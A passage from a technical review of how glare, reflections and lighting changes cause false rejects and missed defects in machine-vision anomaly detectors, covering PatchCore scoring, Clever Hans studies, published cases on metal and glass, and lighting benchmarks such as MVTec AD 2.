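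Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the same mechanism on everyday photographs in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*. They trained a detector to treat horses as anomalies and other pictures as normal, using horse photographs studied by Lapuschkin and colleagues, about a fifth of which carry a source tag. The detector's heatmaps highlighted the tag and, in other photographs, bars and fences, because many of the horses were jumping or stood in enclosures. As they point out, the model cannot distinguish features that will be unwanted later from others that separate the training images well. They call their method one-class, but this training set included labelled anomalies, so a feature could correlate with the label as it does for a classifier.

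Some highlights correlate with defects because the defect causes them, as when a dent reflects the lamp's light into the camera. A shallow dent may be visible only through its highlight, so a network that ignored all highlights would miss it.

Other correlations arise when engineers photograph the defective parts in a separate session. Kauffmann and colleagues showed what merging two collections can do when they trained a classifier to find COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They used 2,552 scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all negative, and 440 from a public collection on GitHub, of which 272 were positive. The classifier's accuracy on the test images, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It raised no false alarms on the NIH scans, but it did on 40% of the negative GitHub scans (10 of 25). The pretrained network beneath the classifier had grouped scans partly by the lettering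 printed on them. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a 2026 review, finds similar problems with background textures, watermarks and the properties of particular scanners.

Annotators can also introduce the error when they outline defects by hand to train a network that classifies each pixel. A dent on chrome is visible mainly through the reflection it distorts, so annotators outline the bright and dark areas, which shift when the lamp moves even though the dent stays in place. The network then learns to mark a pattern of shading, and will also mark it on an undamaged curved surface.

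### How PatchCore scores an image

PatchCore is a good example of how an anomaly detector gives a highlight a high score, because each step of its calculation is simple. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) reported that it achieved an AUROC of up to 99.6% on MVTec AD, a public dataset of 5,354 images in 15 product categories.

PatchCore uses a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, and does not change its weights, so the network does not learn which lines on metal are harmless. It takes features from the middle layers because, according to Roth and colleagues, the last layers lose spatial detail and are specialised for classifying everyday objects. An image of 224 × 224 pixels yields a grid of 784 patches (28 × 28), each described by a vector of features. PatchCore averages each vector with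 those of neighbouring patches, so a highlight a few pixels wide changes the vectors of several patches.

The vectors from all the good training images form a memory bank. According to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), two or three hundred images produce about 200,000 vectors, which is too many to search quickly for each new image. PatchCore therefore keeps a small subset, sometimes 1%, which it builds by repeatedly adding the vector farthest from those it has already chosen.

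This choice matters for reflections. Suppose 20 of the 200,000 vectors come from an unusual highlight on one good part. If PatchCore kept a random 1%, the chance of losing all 20 would be 0.99²⁰, or 82%, and the next part with that highlight would look unfamiliar. Greedy selection favours vectors that are unlike the rest, so it tends to keep at least one of them. *LUMIN* (2026) notes that methods of this family limit the distance from any candidate to its nearest retained neighbour, whereas random selection does not. If that distance is at most r, discarding the other vectors can raise a patch's distance to the bank by at most r. The drawback is that greedy selection also tends to keep the patches of a scratch that somebody overlooked in a "good" training image.

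To inspect a part, PatchCore computes the distance from each patch to the nearest vector in the bank and bases the image's score on the largest of the 784 distances. A patch can match a vector from any position in the training images, so a highlight that has moved along the handle may still match one in the training images if its shape and surroundings look similar. PaDiM, an earlier detector, compares each patch only with training patches from the same position, so it depends more on how accurately the part is placed.

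### A highlight that outscores a scratch

An example with two invented features shows how this goes wrong. The first feature is the brightness of a patch and the second is the sharpness of its edges, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The memory bank holds the vectors (0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2) for ordinary metal and (0.9, 0.3) for a broad, soft highlight.

A good handle arrives slightly rotated, and a tightly curved edge produces a narrow highlight at (0.9, 0.8). Its nearest neighbour is the soft highlight, and the distance is

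√((0.9 − 0.9)² + (0.8 − 0.3)²) = 0.50

A second handle has a faint scratch at (0.35, 0.4). The nearest vector is (0.4, 0.2), at a distance of

√((0.35 − 0.4)² + (0.4 − 0.2)²) = 0.21

The threshold must be at least 0.50 to pass the good handle and below 0.21 to catch the scratched one. No threshold does both.

PatchCore then multiplies the largest distance by a weight that is higher when the nearest vector is unusual among the good patches. In this example, the unusual vector is the one for the soft highlight. With all three vectors counted as neighbours, the formula in Roth and colleagues' paper gives 0.37 for the highlight and 0.15 for the scratch. Both scores fall, but the highlight's score is still about two and a half times the scratch's.

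Adding a sharp highlight from another good handle to the bank, at (0.85, 0.75), reduces the new highlight's distance to 0.07 and leaves the scratch's at 0.21, so a threshold of 0.15 now separates them. The extra vector also makes the system miss some defects. A brightly lit scratch at (0.8, 0.7) used to be 0.41 away from the bank and is now 0.07 away, below the threshold.

In some versions of PatchCore, adding a single example to the memory bank lowers the defect score less. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* averages the distances to the nine nearest vectors, which makes the score less sensitive to one unrepresentative entry. If one vector lies 0.05 from the highlight and the next eight lie 0.50 away, the average is 0.45, and the part still looks defective. An operator can correct the bank in that version, and how thinly a bank covers the good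 parts predicted where corrections help.

### Reconstruction, distillation and flow models

An unfamiliar highlight can also raise the scores of anomaly detectors that have no memory bank. The explanations below follow from how these detectors calculate their scores, not from measurements of glare.

An autoencoder trained only on images of good parts compresses an image and rebuilds it. The defect score is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image. If the autoencoder rebuilds a saturated highlight of brightness 1.0 at 0.6, each pixel of the highlight adds 0.16 to the score. If it rebuilds a faint scratch of brightness 0.45 as plain metal at 0.40, each pixel of the scratch adds only 0.0025, or 1/64 as much. The highlight therefore dominates the score, even though the autoencoder removed the scratch as intended.

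*Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection* describes a version of distillation in which a student network learns to reproduce a pretrained teacher network's outputs on images of good parts. The student has the same architecture as the teacher but starts with random weights. Their outputs should differ on unfamiliar content, and this difference is the anomaly score. A new highlight is as absent from the student's training as a new scratch. The student's output may still happen to match the teacher's on either, so the size of the error is hard to predict.

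A flow model learns a reversible mapping that turns the features of good parts into a bell-shaped distribution, and it gives a high score to features it maps far from the centre. The score grows with the square of the distance in each direction. A highlight four standard deviations from the centre adds 8 to the score, while a scratch two standard deviations away adds 2.

*From Lab to Factory* (2025) reports that most of the detection methods it considers, including those based on reconstruction and on stored features, cope badly with low image quality in factories or are not robust. Low image quality covers much more than reflections, so this finding gives little indication of how much glare contributes.

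### How the threshold inherits the lighting

Engineers usually set the threshold with validation images held back from training. They might choose the score that 1% of the good validation parts exceed. If they photographed all those parts under the same lamp in the same week, the threshold allows only for the variation in highlights that occurred that week.

Suppose the scores of good parts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.04. A threshold that rejects 1% of them is 0.20 + 2.33 × 0.04 ≈ 0.293. A new lamp then produces slightly sharper highlights and raises every score by 0.06, although the network and the parts are unchanged. The threshold is now 0.83 standard deviations above the new mean, and the station rejects about 20% of the good parts.

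Taking the maximum over many patches makes this worse. If each of the 784 patches independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, 7.5% of good images would contain at least one patch above it. In practice, neighbouring patches are not independent, and a single highlight can push a cluster of them over the threshold.

Validation images that cover more lighting conditions give a more realistic threshold. But if highlights score high in those images, the threshold will be higher and more scratches will pass. A change in the images can also lower the scores. The station then flags fewer parts, which an operator may welcome, but it misses more defects.

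### What the Clever Hans studies found

Two studies from Technische Universität Berlin examined which parts of an image raise its anomaly score. The earlier one, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, tested three detectors on MVTec AD: an autoencoder; a kernel density estimator, which measures how far an image's pixels are from the training images' pixels; and a deep one-class model, which measures distance in the features of a pretrained network.

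The researchers traced each score back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts at the output and works backwards, dividing the score at every layer among the inputs that contributed to it. For a squared distance the division is easy, because each pixel's share is its own squared difference. MVTec AD includes outlines of the real defects, so the researchers could compare the resulting heatmap with the outline and define

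Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

Detection accuracy is the AUROC. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the outline, which is 100% for a perfect match and 0% when they do not overlap. A high Clever Hans score means the detector ranks the images correctly but its heatmap fits the defects poorly.

| Detector and product | AUROC | Explanation accuracy | Clever Hans score | What raised the score in an example image |
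|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density estimator, wood | 94.7% | 32.1% | 62.6 | the grain, more than the small holes |
| Autoencoder, bottle | 95.0% | 25.9% | 69.1 | fine detail on the outer part, although the contamination was in the centre |
| Deep one-class model, zipper | 92.4% | 17.5% | 74.9 | the edge of the fabric, more than the open zipper |

The study attributes these errors mainly to the structure of the detectors and less to the training data. Because each image has tens of thousands of pixels, all the training images are at similar distances from a new one. The density estimator therefore in effect measures how much the new image differs from an average image, and wood grain always differs from the average. The autoencoder could rebuild the large contamination on the bottle more easily than some harmless detail near the edge. The deep model's pretrained network compresses some of the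 information that might reveal an anomaly.

Cosine similarity, however, can be low even when the detector has found the defect. If a heatmap marks the whole rim of a square stain of 10 × 10 pixels and nothing else, it scores only 60%, even though responding to the rim is enough to detect the stain. The Clever Hans score can therefore exaggerate the problem, and it is also subject to other limits of attribution maps.

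The same study tested handwritten digits with artificial changes. When the change was in brightness, the density estimator and the autoencoder reached an AUROC of 100%. The deep model reached only 13.7%, meaning it usually gave the altered digits lower anomaly scores than the normal ones. The benchmark counts detecting the brightness change as a success, but on a production line the same sensitivity could cause a false reject whenever a lamp brightens.

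As a fix, the researchers put the three scores on a common scale and averaged them. The combined detector had a lower AUROC than the deep model alone but also a lower Clever Hans score, and they ranked it first on the two measures together. Its heatmaps still matched the outlines poorly. The researchers expected the combined detector to generalise better but did not test it under changed conditions.

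The later study by Kauffmann and colleagues did change the conditions. It used a simple detector called D2Neighbors, which compares an image pixel by pixel with the training images and scores the image by its squared distance to the nearest ones. The researchers kept the five MVTec AD categories in which D2Neighbors had an F1 score above 0.9: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

The researchers extended relevance propagation to attribute the score to spatial frequencies as well. High frequencies are the finest details, such as noise and hairs, and low frequencies are gradual shading. The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, and its inverse restores the image exactly. Inserting both steps in front of the detector leaves every score unchanged, but lets the researchers stop the backward calculation between the two steps and see how much each frequency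 contributed. The real defects appeared mostly in the middle frequencies, but part of the score came from high frequencies, including the print on capsules, specks on pills and individual toothbrush hairs.

To test whether this mattered, they changed how the software shrinks each photograph to 224 × 224 pixels. The original method copies the nearest pixel, which leaves a rough image. The replacement averages neighbouring pixels, which improves image quality by removing much of the fine noise. But the average F1 of D2Neighbors fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defective parts it missed rose from 4% to 26%.

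An invented example shows how smoother images can cause missed defects. Suppose a scratch differs from the nearest good image by 0.3 on each of 100 pixels, and noise makes 50,000 other pixels differ by 0.02. The scratch adds 100 × 0.3² = 9 to the score and the noise adds 50,000 × 0.02² = 20. A good part scores 20 and the scratched part scores 29, so a threshold of 22 separates them. If smoothing halves the noise to 0.01 per pixel, the noise adds only 5, and the scratched part passes with a score of 14.

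A variant of D2Neighbors that adds up plain differences instead of squared ones gives widespread noise more weight. Its F1 fell further, from 0.93 to 0.74. The F1 of a variant that uses fourth powers fell from 0.91 to 0.83.

PatchCore also lost accuracy, although it compares features and considers only the most unusual region. These are the F1 scores before and after the change of resizing:

| Category | D2Neighbors before | D2Neighbors after | PatchCore before | PatchCore after |
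|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Capsule | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Pill | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Toothbrush | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Wood | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Most of the drop in PatchCore's average score comes from toothbrushes. Without them, the average would have fallen only from 0.93 to 0.91. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that the pretrained network reacts strongly to the bristles' regular pattern, and that thin bent hairs no longer stand out after the smoothing weakens them.

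To fix this, the researchers blurred every image with an 11 × 11 pixel filter, both before training and in use. In the preprint, the F1 scores with the blur after the change in resizing were 0.93 for D2Neighbors and 0.96 for PatchCore, which was higher than PatchCore's original score. A version of the study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute to which several of the researchers belong.

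The spurious feature in this experiment was high-frequency image content, not glare, and the detector missed defects rather than falsely rejecting good parts. Two findings should still apply to reflections. A detector trained only on good parts can rely on irrelevant image content while its test results look excellent, and a harmless change in imaging can then push its scores across a fixed threshold. The evidence for these findings is strong because the researchers changed one step and used the same photographs.

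The blur would probably work less well on chrome. It worked in the five categories because their defects showed mostly in the middle frequencies, and hairline scratches on chrome may not show there. A blur with a standard deviation of two pixels leaves a bright line one pixel wide with about a fifth of its contrast, whether the line is a reflection or a scratch, but barely changes a highlight 50 pixels wide.

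### Vision-language models as inspectors

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models be Guided to Improve Industrial Anomaly Detection?* (2025), the model receives a picture of a normal part for reference, a picture of the part to inspect and a list of possible defects, and chooses from lettered answers. Some questions state that the part has a defect and ask what it looks like, with "a white spot" among the options. A highlight also fits that description, but because these questions already state that there is a defect, they don't test whether the model can recognise that a bright spot is harmless.

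Many of these models use an image network similar to CLIP, which was trained to match internet pictures with their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues found a shortcut in CLIP. A classifier built on CLIP's features identified eight types of truck with 85.0% accuracy, but only 80.5% after they pasted a text logo into every picture. In more than half of the errors on these altered pictures, the classifier mislabeled the truck as a garbage truck, a class whose photographs often carry such a logo. When they removed the five feature maps (grids of outputs from single filters) that responded most strongly to text, accuracy on the pictures with logos rose to 85.0%. Removing 20 maps lowered accuracy to 81.2%, with or without logos. An inspection system built on a pretrained network can inherit its shortcuts in the same way, though this experiment tested lettering, not reflections.

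Low resolution is another weakness. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026) notes that the image networks in most of these models shrink pictures to 224 × 224 or 336 × 336 pixels, which can erase small defects. When a 640-pixel image is reduced to 224, a scratch three pixels wide shrinks to about one pixel, while a highlight 30 pixels wide is still 10 or 11 pixels wide. Models that accept larger images avoid some of this loss.

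The wording of the question can also change the verdict. *RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested small models that a factory can run on its own computers, using nearly 12,000 questions about 410 images. One model correctly described exposed, frayed copper wires when asked whether a cable had any defects, but reported intact insulation when asked to confirm that the same cable had no major defects. The best small models outperformed GPT-5 Nano, a larger commercial model, but Arunan and colleagues judged they still fell short of what safety-critical inspection requires.

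*RobustMAD* repeats its questions on images with added motion blur or reduced brightness. Darkening an image dims its highlights along with everything else, but does not move them or create new ones. The benchmark therefore does not show how often a reflection on a good part would lead these models to report a defect.

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-View Reflective Surface Inspection via Semantic-Saliency Cross-Verification*, study 94 smartphone cover glasses photographed from several viewpoints. A vision-language model draws labelled boxes around possible defects. A second network reconstructs the normal appearance of the glass and marks where the photograph differs from it. The system ranks a box higher when the two agree. This should demote boxes drawn around nothing unusual, but it protects less well against glare, because an unfamiliar highlight can attract a box and also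 cause a large reconstruction error in the same place. The extra viewpoints may help more, because a highlight moves across the glass when the camera moves. Nguyen and colleagues measure how much of the evidence for defects the views recover together, which is a form of recall and does not measure how many good glasses the system would reject.

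## Reported cases on metal, glass and glossy parts

Published cases of reflections misleading an inspection system vary widely in the strength of their evidence. The usual picture of a false alarm on a bright area shows where the alarm was, but the same spot may also contain dust, a stain or the edge of the part. A heatmap adds an estimate of which region raised the score, but it does not show whether the network responded to the region's brightness, shape or texture. An experiment that changes only the light is stronger evidence if it changes the right property of the light.

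### Stained aluminium and overexposed areas

Mao, Fulir and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential PatchCore*, avoided the difficulties of a complicated shape by inspecting 18 flat, uncoated aluminium plates of 10 × 12 cm with a slight brushed texture. A robot arm carried a camera inside a ring-shaped lamp and photographed each plate from 12 positions, and the software masked out the plate's borders. Seven plates had scratches, bumps and dents. On one side of each of these, the researchers added water stains, fingerprints and numbered stickers, which the detector was supposed to ignore.

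The detector was a version of PatchCore that builds its memory bank gradually, so that large images fit into the memory of an ordinary graphics card. After training on ten clean plates, it produced these results:

| Feature on the plate | Share of its area marked | Share with at least one marked pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 80.5% | 99.0% |
| Dent | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Bump | 49.7% | 100% |
| Water stain | 23.5% | 75.9% |
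| Fingerprint | 4.3% | 93.8% |
| Sticker | 34.0% | 100% |

The last column overstates the false alarms, because a mark on a defect that spills onto a nearby stain or fingerprint counts as a detection of that stain or fingerprint. Mao and colleagues therefore call the figures a rough estimate. Even so, the detector marked about a quarter of the stained area as defective, although the metal underneath was sound.

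Most of the false marks on stains lay near the high-contrast edges of overexposed areas or close to real defects. In the researchers' rendered images, a stain's outline is pronounced in bright areas but blurred and hard to see in dark and overexposed ones, which suggests why the light matters. The same stain can therefore look like a dent in one position under the lamp and nearly vanish in another.

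Smoothing also affected the number of false alarms. PatchCore smooths its map of anomaly scores before applying the threshold, and the usual amount of smoothing led to excessive false alarms in overexposed areas. Mao and colleagues halved the width of the smoothing filter, but they give no counts for either setting. Even so, lighting should not be assumed to be the only cause of false alarms on bright patches, since later processing can add to them.

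The study includes a controlled experiment, though on stains rather than reflections. Mao and colleagues rendered two sets of 80 synthetic plates with identical textures, one clean and one with water stains, and trained a detector on each. On the real plates, the detector trained with stains marked 5.3% of the stained area, while the one trained without them marked 15.3%. The detector trained with stains also marked less of the real damage, covering 72.9% of scratches instead of 82.6% and 85.3% of dents instead of 93.1%. Adding a sharp highlight to the memory bank, as in the earlier example, had the same drawback.

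They also rendered plates under a rotated lamp and under a lamp twice as large, but used these images only for training. All the real test images were taken with the same lighting set-up, so their evidence linking overexposure to false alarms comes from inspecting the images.

### One steel plate under changing light

In the experiment described in *Surface Illumination as a Factor Influencing the Efficacy of Defect Recognition* (2024), the light changed and the part did not. The researchers scratched a plate of rolled steel and placed it in a lightproof box with a lining that reflected almost nothing. They photographed it at a fixed exposure while changing the voltage of the lamp. An LED lamp gave the plate an average of 37 to 324 lux, and an incandescent bulb gave it 36 to 270 lux. (Lux measures how much light reaches each square metre, and a typical office has around 500.)

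The network was a U-Net, which labels every pixel as damaged or sound. The researchers had trained it on about 11,000 public images of rolled steel, of which 5,200 showed no defects. Under the LED lamp at 37 lux, it found almost nothing, because pixels in the damaged area had grey levels of only 1 to 5. At 64 lux it found the most pronounced scratches, and at 159 lux it found most of the scratches. The area it marked grew from about 5,000 pixels to 100,000 as the light rose from 35 to 160 lux, then levelled off between 100,000 and 125,000.

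The network's marks matched an expert's outlines best at 196 lux, with a Dice coefficient of 0.93. This coefficient is twice the overlapping area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 means a perfect match. Above about 250 lux, the network marked more small objects that were not defects. Its marks on real scratches also widened, and neighbouring marks merged. A lower Dice coefficient in strong light therefore reflects both false alarms and real scratches whose marks were too wide.

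The lux values apply only to this camera setting, because doubling the exposure time at 100 lux would give the sensor as much light as it received at 200 lux. The experiment mainly tested how the network responds to darker and brighter images of the same scene. The lamps stayed in place while their voltage changed, so the highlights didn't move across the steel. The false objects in strong light show that brightness alone can cause false alarms, but they don't show that the network mistook a lamp's reflection for a scratch.

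The two lamps also gave different results at similar light levels. Under the LED lamp the network found both horizontal and vertical scratches, but under the incandescent bulb it missed nearly all the vertical ones until the light reached 270 lux. The researchers suggest that the bulb's colour made the damage look more like the surrounding steel, and that the training images resembled those taken under the LED lamp. The lamps' size and position could also explain the difference. The LED lamp was a disc 15.8 cm across and 20 cm above the plate, while the much smaller bulb was 12.5 cm above it and farther to one side. Scratches reflect light directionally, as the grooves in brushed metal do, so a small lamp can light up scratches in one direction and leave others dark, depending on where it is. To tell whether colour or position mattered, the researchers would have had to put both lamps in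 the same place behind an opening of the same size.

### Laser sensors and a car mirror

A laser power meter measures a beam by absorbing it in a coated disc, and burns or scratches in the coating make the reading less accurate. Zheng, Fu and Chen (2025), in *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors*, trained a flow model on images of good discs, including synthetic ones. Their real images showed 270 good sensors and 96 damaged ones, and the system flagged 90 of the damaged ones. They report 89.3% accuracy on the good sensors, but the count printed beside it, 210 out of 270, is 77.8%. If the count is correct, the system rejected 60 good sensors, which made up 40% of all its rejects.

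In a picture caption, Zheng and colleagues attribute falsely marked regions on damaged sensors mainly to "edge artifacts or reflection noise". These sensors should be rejected anyway, so the false marks mislead whoever repairs or classifies them but do not cause false rejects. Zheng and colleagues propose that most of the rejected sensors that had been counted as good had faint real defects that the inspectors had missed. A second inspection by people who did not know the system's decision could check this.

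The caption also combines two causes, edge artefacts and reflections, that are hard to tell apart on this product. A metal ring surrounds the coating, and the software crops it out before the analysis. If the crop is slightly off, a sliver of shiny metal remains at the edge of the image, and the bright pixels there are both an edge artefact and a reflection. To prevent the false alarm, an engineer would need to know whether to improve the crop or move the lamp.

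An older study of a curved, mirror-like part reports more false alarms but does not explain them. In *A Robotic Line Scan System with Adaptive ROI for Inspection of Defects*, Huo, Navarro-Alarcon and Chik (2020) inspected part of a car's side mirror with a camera and a bright line-shaped lamp mounted on a robot arm. They arranged the lamp for dark-field lighting, added several defects by hand and used professional inspectors' judgement as the reference. Over five regions of the mirror, the system found 62 of the 67 defects and raised 16 false alarms, about one in five of all its alarms.

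This system did not use a neural network. Its software detected abrupt changes in brightness with the Canny method, a standard edge detector, and reported outlines whose enclosed area exceeded a chosen limit. Huo and colleagues name dust as a source of unwanted edges and set the limit to exclude small specks. They do not give a cause for the 16 alarms that remained.

Reflections could have contributed to the false alarms. The robot's software divided the curved surface into patches and kept the camera at a constant angle over each one, as if the patch were flat. Where the surface tilts a few degrees from the assumed direction, the lamp's reflection may come into view. The number of false alarms ranged from one to five per region, but dust and surface texture could also vary between regions, and the study did not compare the alarms with the local curvature.

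### Phone glass and filled vials

A harmless speck on glass can look much like damage. *Smart-Inspect* (Bhutta, Aslam and colleagues, 2020) scanned smartphone glass one line at a time with a camera that could show defects as small as 0.005 mm. Software cut out every connected white region, and a pretrained network converted each cut-out into a list of features. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, then sorted the regions into scratches, pits, cracks, dust, sensor openings and light reflections.

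The 274 scans produced 226,222 cut-outs, and the researchers labelled 1,070 of them by hand. Only 30 of these were light reflections, compared with 760 scratches, pits and cracks. With so few examples, the classifier had little chance to learn how much harmless reflections vary.

On a clean piece of glass, the system made three errors and classified 97.8% of the regions correctly. On a dusty piece, it misclassified 58 of 235 regions, and its accuracy fell to 75.3%. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the drop to the system mistaking dust for pits, scratches and cracks. The better result on clean glass supports this explanation, although the two pieces may have differed in other ways. On a third piece, which had pits and cracks, the system raised seven false alarms and correctly dismissed only one harmless region.

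In these images, dust and pits both appear as small white regions. The light from dust comes from a loose particle on the glass, so more precise moulding or a steadier lamp would not help. Bhutta and colleagues recommend a dust-free workplace. A second scan after a jet of air could also help, because loose dust would move or disappear while a pit would remain.

Motion provides a similar clue in a filled vial, such as a vaccine vial. If a machine spins the vial and then stops it, the liquid keeps turning for a while and carries loose particles with it. The lamp's reflections and any scratches on the glass stay in place. Subtracting one video frame from the next removes most of what has not moved and leaves the particles.

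The method has predictable false detections and misses. Air bubbles travel with the liquid and can look like particles. Spinning hollows out the liquid's surface, which flattens as the liquid slows down, so reflections in that surface also move. A particle stuck to the glass stays still and disappears from the difference image along with the stationary reflections.

### When glare lets a bad part through

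Reflections can also cause missed defects. On the aluminium plates, the detector missed sections of long scratches where they passed from a bright-field area into a dark-field one. The earlier calculation for striped lighting predicts that a scratch is nearly invisible at this transition, which makes Mao and colleagues' explanation more convincing than most explanations based only on inspecting an image. However, they did not move the lamp to see whether the gap in the scratch moved with it.

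These gaps rarely made the detector miss a scratch entirely. In the test, it marked at least one pixel on 99.0% of the scratches. A long scratch usually extends into an area with better contrast, but a short one could be missed if it lies entirely in the transition zone.

Bumps were harder to outline. In one example image, the detector marked the shadowed part of a bump but missed part of the nearly overexposed side. Across all bumps, it covered only half of the labelled area. Some of this shortfall comes from the labels, because a bump rises gradually from the plate and annotators had trouble deciding where it ended.

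In *Optimizing Defect Detection on Glossy and Curved Surfaces Using Deep Learning*, Yoon, Okwuosa and colleagues (2025) trained and tested eight versions of neural networks on 6,902 images of sound, dented and scratched hairbrush cases. The cases were glossy, heart-shaped and plastic-looking, and buyers reject them for even minor flaws. The best version classified 97.97% of the test images correctly. Across all eight, the networks missed dented cases most often and classified many of them as "normal".

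Yoon and colleagues show a photograph of a case with hard-to-see dents circled, and they attribute the difficulty to the reflective surface. That is plausible, but their data cannot confirm that reflections caused the networks' errors. The images came from a camera with special lighting and a laser sensor that measures surface height. The researchers merged the two kinds of image within each class and report errors for the merged classes. Most of the missed dents could therefore be in the laser images, where camera glare would not explain them.

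Lost detail may also have contributed to the errors. All four network designs were more accurate with larger images. One improved from 91.75% to 95.08% when the image size went from 128 × 128 to 240 × 240 pixels. A larger image preserves small dents better but contains the same reflections. Yoon and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by photographing the dented cases again at the same resolution with the lamp moved.

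Bright light can also make a classifier mistake a bad product for a good one. In *Towards Robust Ferrous Scrap Material Classification with Deep Learning and Conformal Prediction*, dos Santos, Santos and Luz (2024) sorted scrap metal at a steelworks into nine classes. They used 8,147 images of the beds of arriving trucks, taken by a fixed camera over 115 days. Their most accurate network averaged 95.5% on test images. Two of the classes consist of scrap pressed into cubes, and the low-quality cubes contain paint and other contaminants.

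In one image reported by dos Santos and colleagues, the network graded low-quality cubes as high-quality with a probability of 72%. The researchers examined this result with Score-CAM, which produces a heatmap for each class by testing how parts of the image affect that class's score. The heatmap for the low-quality class covered a cube with white paint, which was the right evidence. The heatmap for the high-quality class excluded the paint and covered a cube under intense light. The researchers describe the error twice, in similar words and with the same score, so it may be one case or two.

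Another result from the study suggests how the network could have learned this. In a different image, the heatmap for stamping scrap, a clean material that also goes into high-quality cubes, covered a small area of bright silver metal. If clean scrap is usually brighter than dirty scrap, brightness is useful evidence in most images but misleading when a lamp or the sun lights up one dirty cube. The heatmap fits this account but doesn't prove it, because the network could also have responded to the cube's shape or texture. A simple check would have been to darken only that cube in the image and run the network again.

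The study used conformal prediction as a safeguard against uncertain answers, but it did not catch this error. Instead of a single answer, conformal prediction gives the set of all classes whose probability passes a threshold. The researchers choose the threshold so that the set should contain the correct class 95% of the time. Here the threshold was about 51%. The wrong class had a probability of 72%, which left at most 28% for the correct one. The set therefore contained only the wrong class, and an operator would have taken it for a confident result.

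### How few cases isolate the cause

The cases differ more in their evidence than in the explanations that the researchers offer:

| Product | Error | Suggested cause | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium plates | stains marked, parts of scratches missed | overexposed areas and changes from bright to dark field | remarks on pictures |
| Steel plate | small harmless objects marked | too much light | experiment on brightness, with the lamp in a fixed place |
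| Laser sensors | extra regions marked on damaged sensors | edges or reflections | remark on a picture |
| Car mirror | 16 false alarms | none given | none |
| Phone glass | dust classified as damage | light from dust particles | remark, with a clean piece for comparison |
| Hairbrush cases | dents classified as normal | glossy surface | remark on a picture |
| Scrap cubes | low quality graded as high | one brightly lit cube | heatmap |

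None of these cases shows a neural network rejecting a clean, undamaged part because of a highlight alone. The aluminium plates had stains, the phone glass had dust, the steel plate had scratches, and the laser sensors on which reflections may have caused false marks were damaged. Each of these could have raised the score by itself or together with the light. None of the researchers moved a highlight across a good part and recorded whether the result changed.

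Highlights can still be expected to cause false rejects, because of the optics and the way networks compute their scores, and researchers who test a new method have little reason to study its false alarms one by one. But the cases give no basis for estimating how often these false rejects happen. Several samples are also very small: one steel plate, part of one car mirror and seven damaged aluminium plates.

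Counting how many false alarms fall on highlights would be more informative than showing a hand-picked image, and it requires no new experiment. Suppose highlights cover 5% of the surface in a set of test images. If 40% of the false alarms fall on them, alarms are about 13 times as frequent per unit area there as on the rest of the surface. If only 5% do, the rates are equal, and an image of an alarm on a highlight may show only a coincidence.

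## How much performance falls when the lighting changes

To measure how lighting affects an inspection network, researchers have to photograph the same parts under several lights and compare the scores. A few public benchmarks do this. Some detectors lose more than half their score when the light changes, and others lose very little. The published scores combine false rejects with missed defects, so they don't show how much each contributes to the drop.

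### The same scenes under two kinds of lighting

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 8,000 images of eight products: cans, sheet metal, vials, fruit jelly, rice, fabric, wall plugs and walnuts. The researchers created the dataset because the best detectors' scores on older benchmarks often differed by less than one percentage point. The new images include transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects, and products lit by dark-field light or a backlight. None of the methods they first tested reached an average AU-PRO of 60%.

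The training images show good parts under regular lighting only. The test images show each product under regular lighting, underexposed, overexposed, and with other lighting changes such as extra lamps. The number of conditions ranges from four for fruit jelly to seven for vials.

MVTec, the machine-vision company behind the dataset, keeps the defect outlines for some of the test images secret and scores submissions on its own server. These images form two sets that, according to MVTec, show the same scenes, one under regular lighting and the other under varied lighting. A difference between the two scores therefore comes from the lighting and not from harder parts or defects.

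Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Reality*, list how well seven detectors marked the defective pixels in each set, measured by F1:

| Detector | Regular lighting | Mixed lighting | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% | 12.8 | 58.7% |
| SimpleNet | 17.7% | 8.7% | 9.0 | 50.8% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% | 7.4 | 48.1% |
| RD++ | 19.2% | 16.7% | 2.5 | 13.0% |
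| DSR | 10.9% | 9.5% | 1.4 | 12.8% |
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% | 0.3 | 8.1% |
| RD | 18.1% | 16.7% | 1.4 | 7.7% |

MSFlow, a flow model, was the best of the seven under regular lighting but only fourth under mixed lighting. The performance of RD, a distillation method, fell only slightly. PatchCore's small fall is less meaningful because its performance was already very low under regular lighting.

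The F1 scores are low partly because defects cover so little of each image. If defects cover 0.1% of the pixels, and a detector marks every defective pixel along with 1% of the good ones, only 9% of the marked pixels are defective and the F1 is 17%. The score also depends on a threshold, which the researchers have to choose without seeing the hidden images. Entries in a 2025 challenge raised the best F1 above 50% in both sets.

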